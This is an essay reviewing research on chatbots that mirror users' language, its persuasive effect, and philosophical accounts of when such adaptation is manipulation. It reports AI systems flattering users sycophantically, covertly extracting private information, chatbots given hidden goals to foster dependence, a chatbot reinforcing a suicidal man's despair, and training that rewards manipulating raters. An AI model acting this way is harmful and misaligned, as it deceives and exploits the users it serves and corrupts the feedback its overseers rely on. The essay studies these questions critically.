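Studies of language matching between people have had mixed results. According to McMahon's review, people agreed more with a persuasive message when its language resembled their own, and hostage negotiations with more style matching tended to end better. Candidates who matched their opponent's style in a presidential debate gained in the polls. *The Impact of Dialogue Dynamics in Online Service Resolution* (Villarroal Ordenes, Grewal and colleagues, 2019) reports that customers thought better of how a company handled their complaint when its staff matched their style.

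In three experiments, Niederhoffer and Pennebaker found no significant correlation between style matching and how highly people rated a conversation. In a study of couples, more matching was associated with more positive emotion when they discussed one partner's personal worries, but less positive emotion when they discussed a strain on the relationship. Matching may therefore intensify the mood of a conversation, whether good or bad.

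Much of this evidence is correlational, and success may cause the matching. For example, a hostage-taker who is ready to surrender may start to talk more like the negotiator. The debate result also applies poorly to chatbots, because the candidates were matching each other's language, not that of the voters they won over.

### Four ways to adapt

Suppose a student writes, "idk, advanced physics looks way too hard for me," to a chatbot whose owner sells an advanced physics course. The chatbot could match the student's style: "Advanced physics looks way too hard for everyone at first." It could tailor its argument to what it knows about the student: "You want to be a physiotherapist, and the course explains the forces on a knee." It could agree with the student by replying, "You're right, it's too hard for you," but that would lose the sale. Or it could project a cheerful personality to every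 customer.

A chatbot can do several of these at once, so an experiment has to separate them. The terminology can also be confusing. Shin (2023) uses "linguistic feature alignment" to explain why consumer complaints became more persuasive when people wrote them with a language model. In this explanation, the model improves many features of the text at once, so the complaint suits readers with different preferences. This is not mirroring, because the model doesn't need to know how any of those readers write.

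### Matching style

McMahon's experiment, in which 20 people debated chatbots that matched or avoided their language, also measured persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "Everyone should receive participation awards" from 0 to 100 before and after each debate, and the chatbot argued against them. On average, participants moved 5.7 points towards the matching chatbot's position and 7.2 points towards the position of the chatbot that avoided their language. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.970).

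The matching chatbot reused more of the participant's words than the other chatbot did, scoring 0.62 against 0.32 on a measure of word reuse. Their scores for language style matching were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.52, so the experiment mainly tested the effect of repeating the participant's words.

The two chatbots also differed in other ways that could have hidden a small benefit from mirroring. McMahon suggests that having to repeat participants' words left the matching chatbot less room for new arguments. The other chatbot's roles as an analyst or policy adviser may also have made it sound like an expert.

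McMahon also noticed that the non-matching chatbot had more varied effects. On average, five participants moved away from its position, compared with one for the matching chatbot. McMahon calls this polarising, but with 20 people and three debates per chatbot, the difference could easily be chance.

*Large-scale Linguistic Mimicry* (2024), a University of Chicago thesis, more directly tested whether mirroring makes a system more persuasive. GPT-4 copied people's language about as well as people copy each other, but arguments that matched a reader's linguistic patterns were no more effective than general ones.

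*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports a larger field experiment on mirroring a community's style. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The researchers did not tell the forum's users at the time. Some of the comments came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on past delta-winning comments so that it would pick up the forum's style and norms. These comments won a delta 9% of the time, compared with 17% for generic AI comments and 3% for human ones.

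This result is some evidence against the idea that sounding like one's audience is persuasive, especially since the model had learned from successful comments. But the generic comments came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, so the groups differed in more than style. The confidence intervals also overlap slightly (5% to 14% and 12% to 23%). A forum's style is an average over many people and may not resemble any one user's writing.

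### Tailoring arguments to the person

The Zurich researchers also tested personalized comments. One model guessed each user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, and other models used the guesses to tailor their arguments. These comments won a delta 18% of the time, almost the same rate as the generic ones.

A better-known experiment seemed to show a large benefit. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate issues such as school uniforms, either with each other or with GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of producing greater agreement than a human without it. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4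 was more persuasive about 64% of the time.

That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the information's effect. The odds were 48.7% higher with it, but the confidence interval runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The original paper called this difference significant (p = 0.04), but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (September 2026) attributes that p-value to a calculation error and gives p = 0.07. They now say they cannot conclude from this comparison alone that personalisation made GPT-4 more persuasive.

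GPT-4's messages also had much the same length, readability and use of pronouns whether or not it had the information. If tailoring did help, the benefit probably came from GPT-4's choice of arguments rather than its writing style.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of personalisation much more precisely. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation in any of the three experiments increased it by more than 1 point.

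One of those methods gave the model the participant's own written explanation of their opinion. The model could have copied the participant's wording as well as answered their reasons, but the combined benefit was still tiny. This is only weak evidence against a persuasive effect of mirroring, because the models without the explanation could also see how participants wrote during the conversation and could have mirrored that.

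Other studies of tailored messages have had mixed results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that messages ChatGPT tailored to traits such as personality and political orientation changed people's attitudes and intentions. Argyle (2025) found that tailored messages about controversial US political issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Tailoring seems to have a small effect at best on political issues, where people have often heard the arguments before. It may work better for advertisements.

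### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy can change what people intend to do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or harm. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

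In an earlier version with the same title (2025), willingness to repair the conflict was 28% lower with the sycophantic model than with a non-sycophantic one when the chat was hypothetical, and 10% lower when it was live. The sycophantic model was apparently less likely to ask participants to consider the other person's point of view. Participants still trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

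Agreeing with people is a poor way to change their minds. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people changed their opinion to some extent after talking to a chatbot that opposed them, compared with 33% for a chatbot that reinforced their opinion and 31% for a balanced one. Participants often said that the opposing chatbot reasoned better. The reinforcing chatbot also had less room to change opinions, since someone who already agrees strongly can hardly agree more.

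These results are compatible. A sycophantic chatbot can make people more inclined to do what they were already leaning towards, such as refusing to apologise, but it has trouble persuading them to do something else. For example, the physics company would gain nothing from a chatbot that agreed the course was too hard.

Neither finding shows that mirroring *language* is persuasive, since a chatbot can endorse a decision in any style. Researchers would need to vary agreement and style separately to learn whether mirroring makes the endorsement more persuasive. It might, if people take familiar wording as a sign that the chatbot has understood their side of the story.

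### Projecting a personality

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, tested whether a chatbot's personality affects donations to charity. They built eight chatbots by combining three choices: optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each of the 360 participants talked to one chatbot. Overall, personality did not affect donations.

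People found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent and felt worse after talking to them, yet tended to donate more. Genç and colleagues suggest that pessimistic language can increase compliance by exploiting negative emotions. This tendency needs replication, particularly because, in general, people who trusted their chatbot more donated more. Genç and colleagues also describe one of their earlier studies inconsistently, reporting in one place that optimism increased donations and in another that the chatbot's attitude affected only trust.

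None of the eight chatbots adapted to its user, so the experiment doesn't show whether a gloomy chatbot would raise more from gloomy people. But it does show that a chatbot can be rated higher than another and still influence people less. If that holds for mirroring too, the trust ratings in earlier experiments are a poor guide to whether people would do what a mirroring system asked.

### Getting people to disclose information

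The strongest effect on behaviour comes from research on privacy. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) built chatbots that helped people with ordinary tasks while covertly seeking private information. In a study with 84 people, chatbots that used deliberate communication strategies obtained the specific information they sought about three times as often as chatbots that sought it without them. The most effective version chose its strategy as the conversation developed and succeeded 73% of the time. Users did not notice the manipulation, and they rated the chatbots that used it as more empathetic and trustworthy.

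The study by Zhang and colleagues is good evidence that an adaptive chatbot can influence people without their knowledge. But the chatbot adapted to each user's apparent willingness and ability to share information, and some of its strategies were deceptive. The study did not test whether copying users' language would make them disclose more. Copying might do so by making the conversation feel more natural, since many users saw the questions as a normal part of getting good advice.

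### Persuading without sounding like the user

Some language models are more persuasive than people, even though people tend to write more like other people. This suggests that similarity isn't important for persuasion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to take a quiz with two possible answers to each question. A persuader chatted with them about each question and argued for the right answer or the wrong one. The persuaders were either people, who earned a bonus when they succeeded, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.

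| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| When that answer was right | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| When that answer was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Words per chat | 70 | 14 |
| Words per sentence | 10.9 | 5.4 |
| Difficult words per chat | 17.6 | 2.4 |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, although its messages were about five times as long and much harder to read. The quiz takers were ordinary people typing in a chat window, so they probably wrote more like the human persuaders than like Claude, although Liu and colleagues did not measure this. A system therefore probably does not need to sound like its users to persuade them.

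Length and complexity may not be what persuaded people. Liu and colleagues tested whether five features of the messages could account for Claude's advantage: length, positive or negative tone, cautious words such as *maybe*, and two kinds of emphatic word. Considered together, only words expressing extreme certainty, such as *completely* and *totally*, explained a significant part of it. Even this is uncertain, because another model, DeepSeek v3, used such words more often than Claude but was not significantly more persuasive than people overall.

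Claude's advantage also shrank from about 13 percentage points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth, mainly because people became less willing to accept its wrong answers. One quiz is too short to show whether mirroring would slow that decline by keeping people friendly toward the model or speed it up by making them suspicious.

In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 also wrote differently from the people it debated. Its writing was more analytical and harder to read, although its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at a time. The human debaters told more stories and appealed more to common ground with their opponents. This did not make them more persuasive than GPT-4, and they were less persuasive than GPT-4 when it had personal information about its opponents.

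Information seems to matter more than personalisation. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to focus on facts and evidence, the models moved people 10.6 points towards their position, compared with 8.3 points when told to be as persuasive as possible. This 2.3-point difference is about five times the average effect of personalisation. Across persuasion strategies, each additional factual claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims did not have to be true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

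Models appeal to logic even when nobody asks them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models and classified the persuasive techniques in the replies. In ordinary conversations, the models appealed to logic in 68.9% of their turns, whereas people answering the same questions on Reddit did so in 22.6% of their replies. The models used much the same mix of techniques however the simulated user responded, such as by asking for facts or arguing, although they offered more encouragement in reply to emotional messages. The classification was broad. It counted encouragement as persuasion and found at least one technique in all but three of 7,657 turns. Still, there is little sign that models adjust their persuasive techniques much to the user by default.

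None of this rules out a benefit from mirroring. A long, confident message full of facts can also reuse the reader's words, and might be more persuasive if it did. Persuasion also depends heavily on the setting. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and people, but results varied widely between studies.

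### An experiment that would isolate mirroring

No large published experiment has varied only how closely a language model mirrors its user and measured the effect on persuasion. The two theses come closest, but McMahon's chatbots also differed in the roles they could play. *The Adaptation Paradox*, the experiment with a companion chatbot that adapted its style, measured people's impressions and did not test persuasion.

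The main difficulty in testing whether mirroring makes a system more persuasive is that a model told to mirror someone may also change its arguments. Researchers could avoid this by using one model to write the argument and another to adjust the wording. Each participant would rate a statement and explain their opinion in a paragraph or two. The first model would draft a counterargument from a neutral summary of the explanation, so it would respond to the participant's reasons without seeing their style. The second model would then reword the draft.

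The second model would imitate the participant's own writing for a randomly chosen half of the participants and another participant's writing for the other half, so both groups would read the same range of styles. The researchers would keep average length, reading difficulty and expressions of certainty the same in both groups. Reviewers who didn't know the group assignments would check that rewriting had not added or removed any claims. In a live conversation, the two models could repeat these steps before every reply.

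The researchers would need to measure opinions directly rather than infer persuasion from the text or from participants' impressions. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 1,035 people's beliefs changed after conversations with GPT-4o, which had a hidden goal in some of them. Automated methods could detect manipulative tactics in the transcripts, but the results did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. A high score for mirroring might not indicate persuasion either. McMahon's participants felt slightly more persuaded by the matching chatbot, although they had moved further towards the other one. Neither difference was significant, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on what people report.

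To measure more than immediate changes in opinion, the researchers could also let participants choose whether to donate part of their payment to a relevant charity, and ask for their opinions again a month later. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month.

The necessary number of participants depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, each group needs roughly

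n = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for people's initial ratings. If mirroring adds 2 points, an experiment would need about 1,570 people per group to detect the effect. If mirroring adds only 0.43 points, as personalisation did, the experiment would need about 34,000 per group. An experiment with a few thousand people could therefore rule out an effect comparable to that of facts and evidence, but not a very small one. A small effect could still matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

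Giving some participants strong arguments and others weak ones would help explain any effect of mirroring on persuasion. If mirroring works by making arguments easier to follow, it should help strong arguments most, because readers would also see the flaws in weak ones more easily. If it works by making people like the chatbot, it should help weak arguments too.

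## When does adapting to someone's language become manipulation?

Suppose a child calls the parts of a fraction "pieces of pizza". A tutoring system could say "more pieces means smaller pieces" because the child will understand it, or because children who hear their own words stay online longer. Only the second reason looks like manipulation, so the wording alone can't show whether the system is manipulating the child. Philosophers have proposed several other tests, which give different answers about mirroring.

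### What counts as manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. People know when they are being persuaded with reasons or incentives, or coerced by being left with only one acceptable option, but not when they are being manipulated. The paper describes manipulative practices as hidden, targeted at particular people, and aimed at weaknesses in how those people decide, though strictly only hiddenness is necessary. Mirroring is always targeted, because the system takes its wording from the individual user. On this account, it becomes manipulation when it also influences the user's decisions without the user being aware of it.

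Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, major revision 2026) discusses this among accounts on which manipulation bypasses reason. It is hard to say how much bypassing is enough. If an influence must skip deliberation completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, mirroring hardly ever qualifies, because someone buying a laptop from a chatty sales agent still thinks about the price. If any non-rational influence is enough, dressing up for a job interview also qualifies, since a smart outfit on one day is poor evidence of what someone is normally like. Yet it seems odd to call that manipulation, and mirroring someone to seem likeable is a lot like dressing up.

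Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery, an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to those states. Beliefs should be true, for example, and emotions should suit the situation. By this definition, a mirroring system would be manipulative if it tried to make users falsely believe that it shared their background.

Other philosophers treat some manipulation as pressure, such as nagging or threatening to sulk, which makes refusing unpleasant but not impossible. Copying someone's words puts no pressure on them, though a companion chatbot could add some by replying coldly whenever its user wanted to leave. In 2025 Noggle treated both trickery and pressure as ways of inducing a mistake. On this view, people who give in to pressure make the mistake of acting against their own better judgement.

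*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines manipulation by AI systems that act only by producing text. A system's message is manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the system because the message bypassed their rational deliberation, gave them a faulty belief or other mental state, or put them under pressure. A response can benefit a system by raising its score on whatever its training rewards, such as users' ratings. Requiring a benefit separates manipulation that training encourages from random error.

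The definition does not require the system to have any intent. Kenton and colleagues concede that it is broad enough to include a joke that works by making someone briefly believe something false, but they would rather know about harmless cases than miss harmful ones. Applying the definition to mirroring requires knowing what the training rewarded and why the user responded.

### An argument against mirroring

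The case against mirroring can be set out in four premises:

1. Mirroring makes users trust a system more without giving them a reason to.
2. Users do not notice it.
3. The operator, meaning the company or organisation that runs the system, gains from the extra trust.
4. Influence of this kind is manipulative.

If all four are true, mirroring is manipulative. But each is true only in some circumstances.

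There is little evidence that mirroring increases trust. This matters because, as Susser and colleagues point out, an attempt to manipulate someone counts as manipulation only if it works, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. They therefore judge a practice by whether a reasonable person should expect it to manipulate people. A company that had tested mirroring on its users and seen their trust rise should expect mirroring to manipulate them, but one that had only read the published experiments could reasonably be unsure.

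Mirroring a user's language can justify some trust when it shows that the system has understood the question. It becomes manipulation only when it leads the user to trust the system more than the system deserves.

Users sometimes fail to notice mirroring. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, people thought a chatbot instructed to adapt to them was adapting less than one that wasn't. Unnoticed copying can still affect people's judgement. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *When It's An Error To Mirror*, people watched videos of interviews and rated an interviewee who copied a condescending interviewer's body language as less competent than one who didn't, though they reported no awareness of the copying. These people were onlookers, however, and users might notice more quickly when a chatbot copies their own language. Many speakers of African American English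 noticed when a model used their dialect, and some disliked it.

Influence may be hidden even when a user notices the words. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to defining manipulation as hidden influence because it is unclear what has to be visible. Nobody understands every psychological mechanism that affects them. Susser and colleagues reply that people can manage with reliable assumptions. A smoker who sees a graphic warning on a cigarette packet assumes that health officials want to discourage smoking. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to add the warnings, hoping that smokers would drink instead, the influence would be hidden even though smokers could see the picture.

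A student whose physics tutor copies the student's word *ball* and never says *projectile* will assume, if the question comes up at all, that the tutor is trying to be clear. If that is the real purpose, nothing important is hidden, even if the student never notices the copying. But if the tutor does it to sell an advanced course, the influence is hidden even from a student who notices. The argument that mirroring is manipulative should therefore start from the premise that users do not know *why* the system mirrors them.

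Operators often gain from users' trust. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) argues that firms profit from keeping people engaged and so have a strong incentive to design chatbots that build rapport. The incentive is weaker for a firm that sells a tutoring system to a school at a fixed yearly price, though the school may be more likely to renew if its students like the system.

Manipulation does not require the manipulator to gain anything. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who loves martinis but agrees that an evening of drinking would be a bad idea. Friends secretly arrange for articles about the calories in alcohol to appear in the person's social media feed, and the person decides not to drink. The friends have manipulated this person, even though the decision is a better one. An operator's gain matters mainly as a warning, because it gives the operator a reason to want users'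 trust whether or not the system deserves it.

The last premise depends on which account is correct. On Susser and colleagues' account, intentionally hiding the purpose is enough for manipulation. On Noggle's 1996 account, someone must also be trying to produce a false belief, a misplaced desire or an unsuitable emotion. Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is always careless and sometimes overt, as nagging and guilt trips seem to be. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk now calls this carelessness "indifference", because "careless" wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy. On this view, manipulators choose a method because it works and don't care whether it reveals good reasons to the person they are influencing.

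The argument is strongest when limited to cases that combine a hidden purpose with the indifference Klenk describes. An operator manipulates its users if it mirrors their language to gain their trust, time or money, hides that purpose, and doesn't care whether they have good reason to give these things. By this standard, mirroring is not always manipulative, and judging a particular case requires evidence about why the operator chose to mirror.

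### People do it too

One objection is that people mirror each other all the time, mostly without meaning to, and people rarely mind. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that even manipulation is not typically bad. Cohen counts many small non-rational influences as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier, and calls them a "social lubricant".

But people also mirror on purpose. Time magazine has advised readers to imitate the other side's language and behaviour in tough negotiations. *The chameleon effect* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2026) reports that copying body language is one of the top tips Google and ChatGPT give people who want to be liked. Someone who follows this advice to win a negotiation is doing much the same as an operator that mirrors customers to win sales. Unplanned mirroring between friends is innocent, but that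 doesn't make either of these innocent.

Even when influence is unavoidable, that does not excuse using it deliberately for one's own ends. Operators might object that every system has to use some wording, and that language models mirror people unasked. Defenders of nudges, which are design choices that steer behaviour without forbidding options or changing incentives much, make a similar argument. They say that since something has to go at eye level in a cafeteria, it is not manipulative to put fruit there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door just before it closes.

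An operator can also optimise mirroring across millions of conversations, which no individual can do. Suppose one customer in ten buys a product. A salesperson who mirrored 1,000 customers and spoke normally to 1,000 others would have a good chance of detecting a benefit only if mirroring raised the share who buy by about 3.8 percentage points. With a million customers in each group, a company could detect an increase of 0.12 points, or about 12,000 extra sales in every 10 million conversations. It could test thousands of ways to mirror and keep those that produced the most sales, without knowing why they worked. Krook adds that a system can draw on information a person would struggle to use, such as how fast a customer types or how long they look at a page.

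Scale makes manipulation more harmful, but it can't turn innocent influence into manipulation. A clear explanation doesn't become manipulative when a million students read it. Optimisation can turn influence into manipulation, because it selects wording for its results. If sales are the only result that counts, it selects wording that sells, regardless of customers' reasons for buying. People who unthinkingly pick up a friend's phrases, by contrast, aren't selecting wording at all.

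### Familiar words help people think

Another objection is that mirroring can support reasoning instead of bypassing it. A student who doesn't have to decode *deceleration of the projectile* has more attention left for the physics. Some of the chatbot experiments also found that mirroring made conversations take less effort.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that even good reasons can be tools of manipulation. In one of Gorin's examples, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie and spends the two months beforehand giving you sensible advice and sound arguments so that you will believe it. You have good reason to follow the advice, and your reasoning works perfectly, but they are manipulating you. They have to leave the country before telling the lie, so you never come to any harm. A companion that explained things clearly in its user's own words, solely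 so that the user would later trust its recommendation of an insurance policy, would be manipulating the user in the same way.

Whether mirroring is manipulative depends on whether the operator uses it because it makes things clear, so clear wording alone does not rule out manipulation. The operator's decisions can provide evidence of its reasons. If a test shows that mirroring lengthens sessions but leaves students' understanding unchanged, and the operator keeps it anyway, clarity was probably not the reason for it.

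### Can a system manipulate without intending to?

Several accounts of manipulation require an intention, which a language model may not have. Susser and colleagues say that the hiddenness must be intended. Krook's three components of manipulation are an intention to change a decision, an incentive to do so, and the ability to deny it plausibly. Krook's main example is a chatbot whose conversations allegedly contributed to a man's death. Krook calls it almost a textbook case of AI manipulation, but does not show that anyone had the required intention.

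If an operator tells its system to mirror users, the intention can be the operator's. The objection about intention applies only when nobody asked for the mirroring.

Manipulation may not require conscious intent. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks are neglecting her. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty, though she does not consciously intend this. It seems plausible that Joan is manipulating them, and if so, people can manipulate without knowing it. Marcia Baron suggests that it is enough to aim to get one's way and be reckless about how one does it. But Joan has unconscious motives, and it is unclear whether a language model has anything comparable.

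The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out other possibilities for algorithms. They may manipulate only in a looser sense of the word, or an algorithm may be manipulative when its designers did not take enough care to keep it from influencing people in manipulative ways. This last option seems the most useful for mirroring, because it gives companies a reason to look for unplanned manipulation.

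### Five cases

The table applies four of the accounts to five systems. Each cell shows whether the system is manipulating its user under that account, or what the answer depends on.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Bypassing reason (Raz) | Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Kenton and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor uses a child's words for fractions | No | No | No | No |
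| The same tutor mirrors to lengthen sessions | Yes | Unclear | Only if it aims to mislead the child | If training rewarded long sessions and the child stays by mistake |
| A sales agent copies slang | Not if its purpose is obvious | Unclear | If it aims to seem like "one of us" | If training rewarded sales and the slang misleads the customer |
| A companion matches a user's despair | If the operator intended a hidden influence | Unclear | If someone aims to deepen the despair | If training rewarded engagement and despair keeps the user there |
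| A model learned to mirror from approval ratings | No | Unclear | No | If mirroring wins ratings by misleading users |

Raz's account gives few firm answers because it is unclear how far an influence has to distort someone's reasoning.

Suppose a child thinks 1/8 is bigger than 1/6 because 8 is bigger than 6. The tutor asks, "If you cut the pizza into 8 pieces instead of 6, is each piece bigger or smaller?" The tutor takes the words "pizza" and "pieces" from the child, but the child has to work out the answer. This is not manipulation under any of the accounts. Even if the tutor's training rewarded correct answers, the child gives the right one by understanding the question.

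Suppose the company mirrors children because it makes more money when they stay longer. The tutor might ask the same question about the pizza. On Susser and colleagues' account this is manipulation if it works, because the child assumes the tutor talks this way to teach. They discuss a similar worry about Uber, whose app told drivers trying to stop work that they were just short of an arbitrary earnings target. The tutor is less blatant, since it doesn't wait until the child wants to leave. On Noggle's account the tutor might not be manipulating the child at all, since a child who stays because it is pleasant to be understood need not have any false belief or unsuitable emotion.

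The longer sessions might also teach the child more. The influence would still be hidden, but the extra learning might justify it. On one common view, manipulation always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it, so an open method would still be better if it worked as well. *The Adaptation Paradox* offers a possible example of an open method. People who designed their chatbot's picture felt more rapport with it, and they knew what they had chosen.

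When a sales agent copies a customer's slang, the attempt to influence is easier to notice. If a customer writes, "ngl that laptop's kinda pricey", and the agent replies, "ngl it is, but it'll last you years", the customer can see the slang and probably knows that the agent wants a sale. Susser and colleagues' account therefore would not readily count this as manipulation, unless the agent passes for an impartial adviser or a human being.

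Gorin's example of a sceptical politician who quotes Scripture to win religious voters is a reason to be less lenient. The voters reason well from what they hear, conclude that the candidate is like them and vote accordingly, but the candidate has manipulated them. Slang could create a similar false impression of shared background, and it is even less relevant to the decision, because a president's religious views might affect policy, while the customer learns nothing about the laptop from how the agent talks.

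A companion chatbot that mirrors a user's despair could do the most harm. In 2023, a Belgian man who was deeply anxious about the environment killed himself after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. According to press reports that Krook cites, the chatbot systematically reinforced his dark mood, and his widow believes he would still be alive without those conversations. Krook thinks the chatbot created a false sense of trust by mirroring the man's words and reasoning. But it also reportedly told him falsely that his wife and children were dead and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Those messages went far beyond mirroring, so the case is weak evidence of what mirroring does by itself.

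A system that adapts to a user's language must keep form separate from content. If a user writes in short, flat sentences that nothing matters, a companion chatbot can keep its own sentences short and plain without agreeing. It could write, "That sounds really hard. Who could be with you tonight?" Agreeing that nothing matters would be sycophancy about a very dangerous belief.

Whether a companion chatbot that matched a user's hopelessness would be manipulating them depends on facts about the operator and the training. Shen and colleagues, who gave chatbots hidden goals, describe a clear case in which a lonely user confides in a chatbot whose goal is to increase dependence, and the chatbot offers to be the one place the user comes to. A companion that had no such goal and deepened despair by accident would not be manipulative under Susser and colleagues' definition or Kenton and colleagues'.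 It would be just as harmful, so a company can't defend such a system by showing that it meets neither definition.

The accounts disagree most about a model that learned to mirror from approval ratings. This case is partly hypothetical, because preference training mostly reduced mirroring in the open models that researchers have studied. But suppose users rated mirrored replies more highly and training made such replies more common, though no designer wanted or noticed it. Susser and colleagues wouldn't call this manipulation, because nobody intended to hide anything. Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't require intent, so the answer depends on why users gave the high ratings. If the mirrored replies were clearer, the model was learning to explain better, but if their familiar wording made wrong answers seem right, it was learning to manipulate people. Kenton and colleagues worry especially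 about training that rewards a system for manipulating people into giving it better feedback.

The two accounts come closer to agreeing if the company discovers that mirroring raises ratings without improving the answers, and keeps the mirroring for that reason without telling users. The model hasn't changed, but the company now intends a hidden influence. Kenton and colleagues' definition is more useful before that discovery, because the company can use it to decide what to check. Susser and colleagues' account is better suited to deciding whom to blame.

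### When the user is a child

An influence that is obvious to an adult can be hidden from a child. An adult who chats with a sales agent knows that it is meant to sell something, but a seven-year-old may think it is being friendly. The slang-copying agent could therefore be acceptable with adults and manipulative with children, even if it sent both the same messages.

Children also have weaknesses that a system could target. Susser and colleagues discuss a Facebook document, leaked in 2017, about teenagers as young as 14. An Australian newspaper reported that it described how advertisers could reach them when they felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook called the report misleading and said the research was not meant for targeting advertisements. Susser and colleagues consider this the clearest example of a manipulative practice among the three cases they examine. A companion that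 adjusts its tone to a teenager's mood has to detect that mood, so its operator could also learn when the teenager feels stressed or defeated.

Shen and colleagues separate the question of whether an influence is manipulative from the question of whether it is wrong. They name three things that can make an influence worse: the user's vulnerability, the difficulty of reversing what the user does, and an imbalance of power. A child using a tutor at school is vulnerable and has little power, because the school chose the tutor and the child may not be free to stop. Five extra minutes of fractions are a small loss, though, while several years' dependence on a companion would be much harder to undo.

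On the other hand, adults often steer children for their own good without giving reasons. Krook mentions parents who promise rewards for eating vegetables as an example of legal manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that eventually gives her more choices in life. A tutor that mirrors a reluctant child's language to keep them practising for another five minutes might be acceptable for similar reasons.

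Parents and teachers are entitled to steer children because they are responsible for them, but a company does not acquire the same right by selling them a tutor. Those adults would have to know why the tutor mirrors the child's language and agree to it. A school could also fix the length of each session in advance, so that the company has no incentive to use mirroring to prolong it.

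## May a system change how its users speak?

People pick up words from the systems they talk to, whether or not those systems mirror them. Some designers have relied on this tendency, for example to get callers to use words that a telephone service can recognise. Chatbots may also change their users' wording without anyone planning it. Whether such a change is acceptable depends partly on how long it lasts and whom it benefits.

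### Leading callers towards words the system knows

Let's Go, a telephone system built at Carnegie Mellon University, gave out bus times in Pittsburgh. Raux and Eskenazi's *Non-Native Users in the Let's Go!! Spoken Dialogue System* (2004) reports that it made about 20 errors for every 100 words from native speakers of English and 52 for every 100 from non-native speakers. Accent probably caused most of the gap, but wording contributed. Many non-native speakers began the name of a stop with "the intersection of", while native speakers just named the two streets, and the system's vocabulary did not include *intersection*. Some non-native speakers also asked for the "bus timing" instead of the "bus schedule".

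Raux and Eskenazi wrote 35 sentences that the system could handle and made it steer callers towards them. The system chose the sentence that could be matched to its transcript of the caller's speech by adding, removing or replacing the fewest words. A caller who said "I want to go the airport" would hear "Did you mean: I want to go TO the airport?", with stress on the missing word. If the caller agreed, the system continued as if they had said the full sentence.

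Raux and Eskenazi wanted their system to teach callers idiomatic English as well as find them a bus, but they ran only a small pilot and did not report whether callers changed their wording. The method often worked when a sentence had a small grammatical error. When the system misrecognized a place name or too many words, callers had to reject one wrong suggestion after another.

*Lexical and Syntactic Priming and Their Impact in Deployed Spoken Dialog Systems* (2009) provides better evidence that callers adopt the system's wording. Stoyanchev and Stent varied the wording of Let's Go's questions for two months and analysed 2,184 calls. When the system asked "Where are you leaving from?", 75% of the answers that contained *leaving* or *leave* used *leaving*. When it asked "Where do you want to leave from?", 43% did. These percentages come from only 55 and 42 answers, because most callers just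 named a place.

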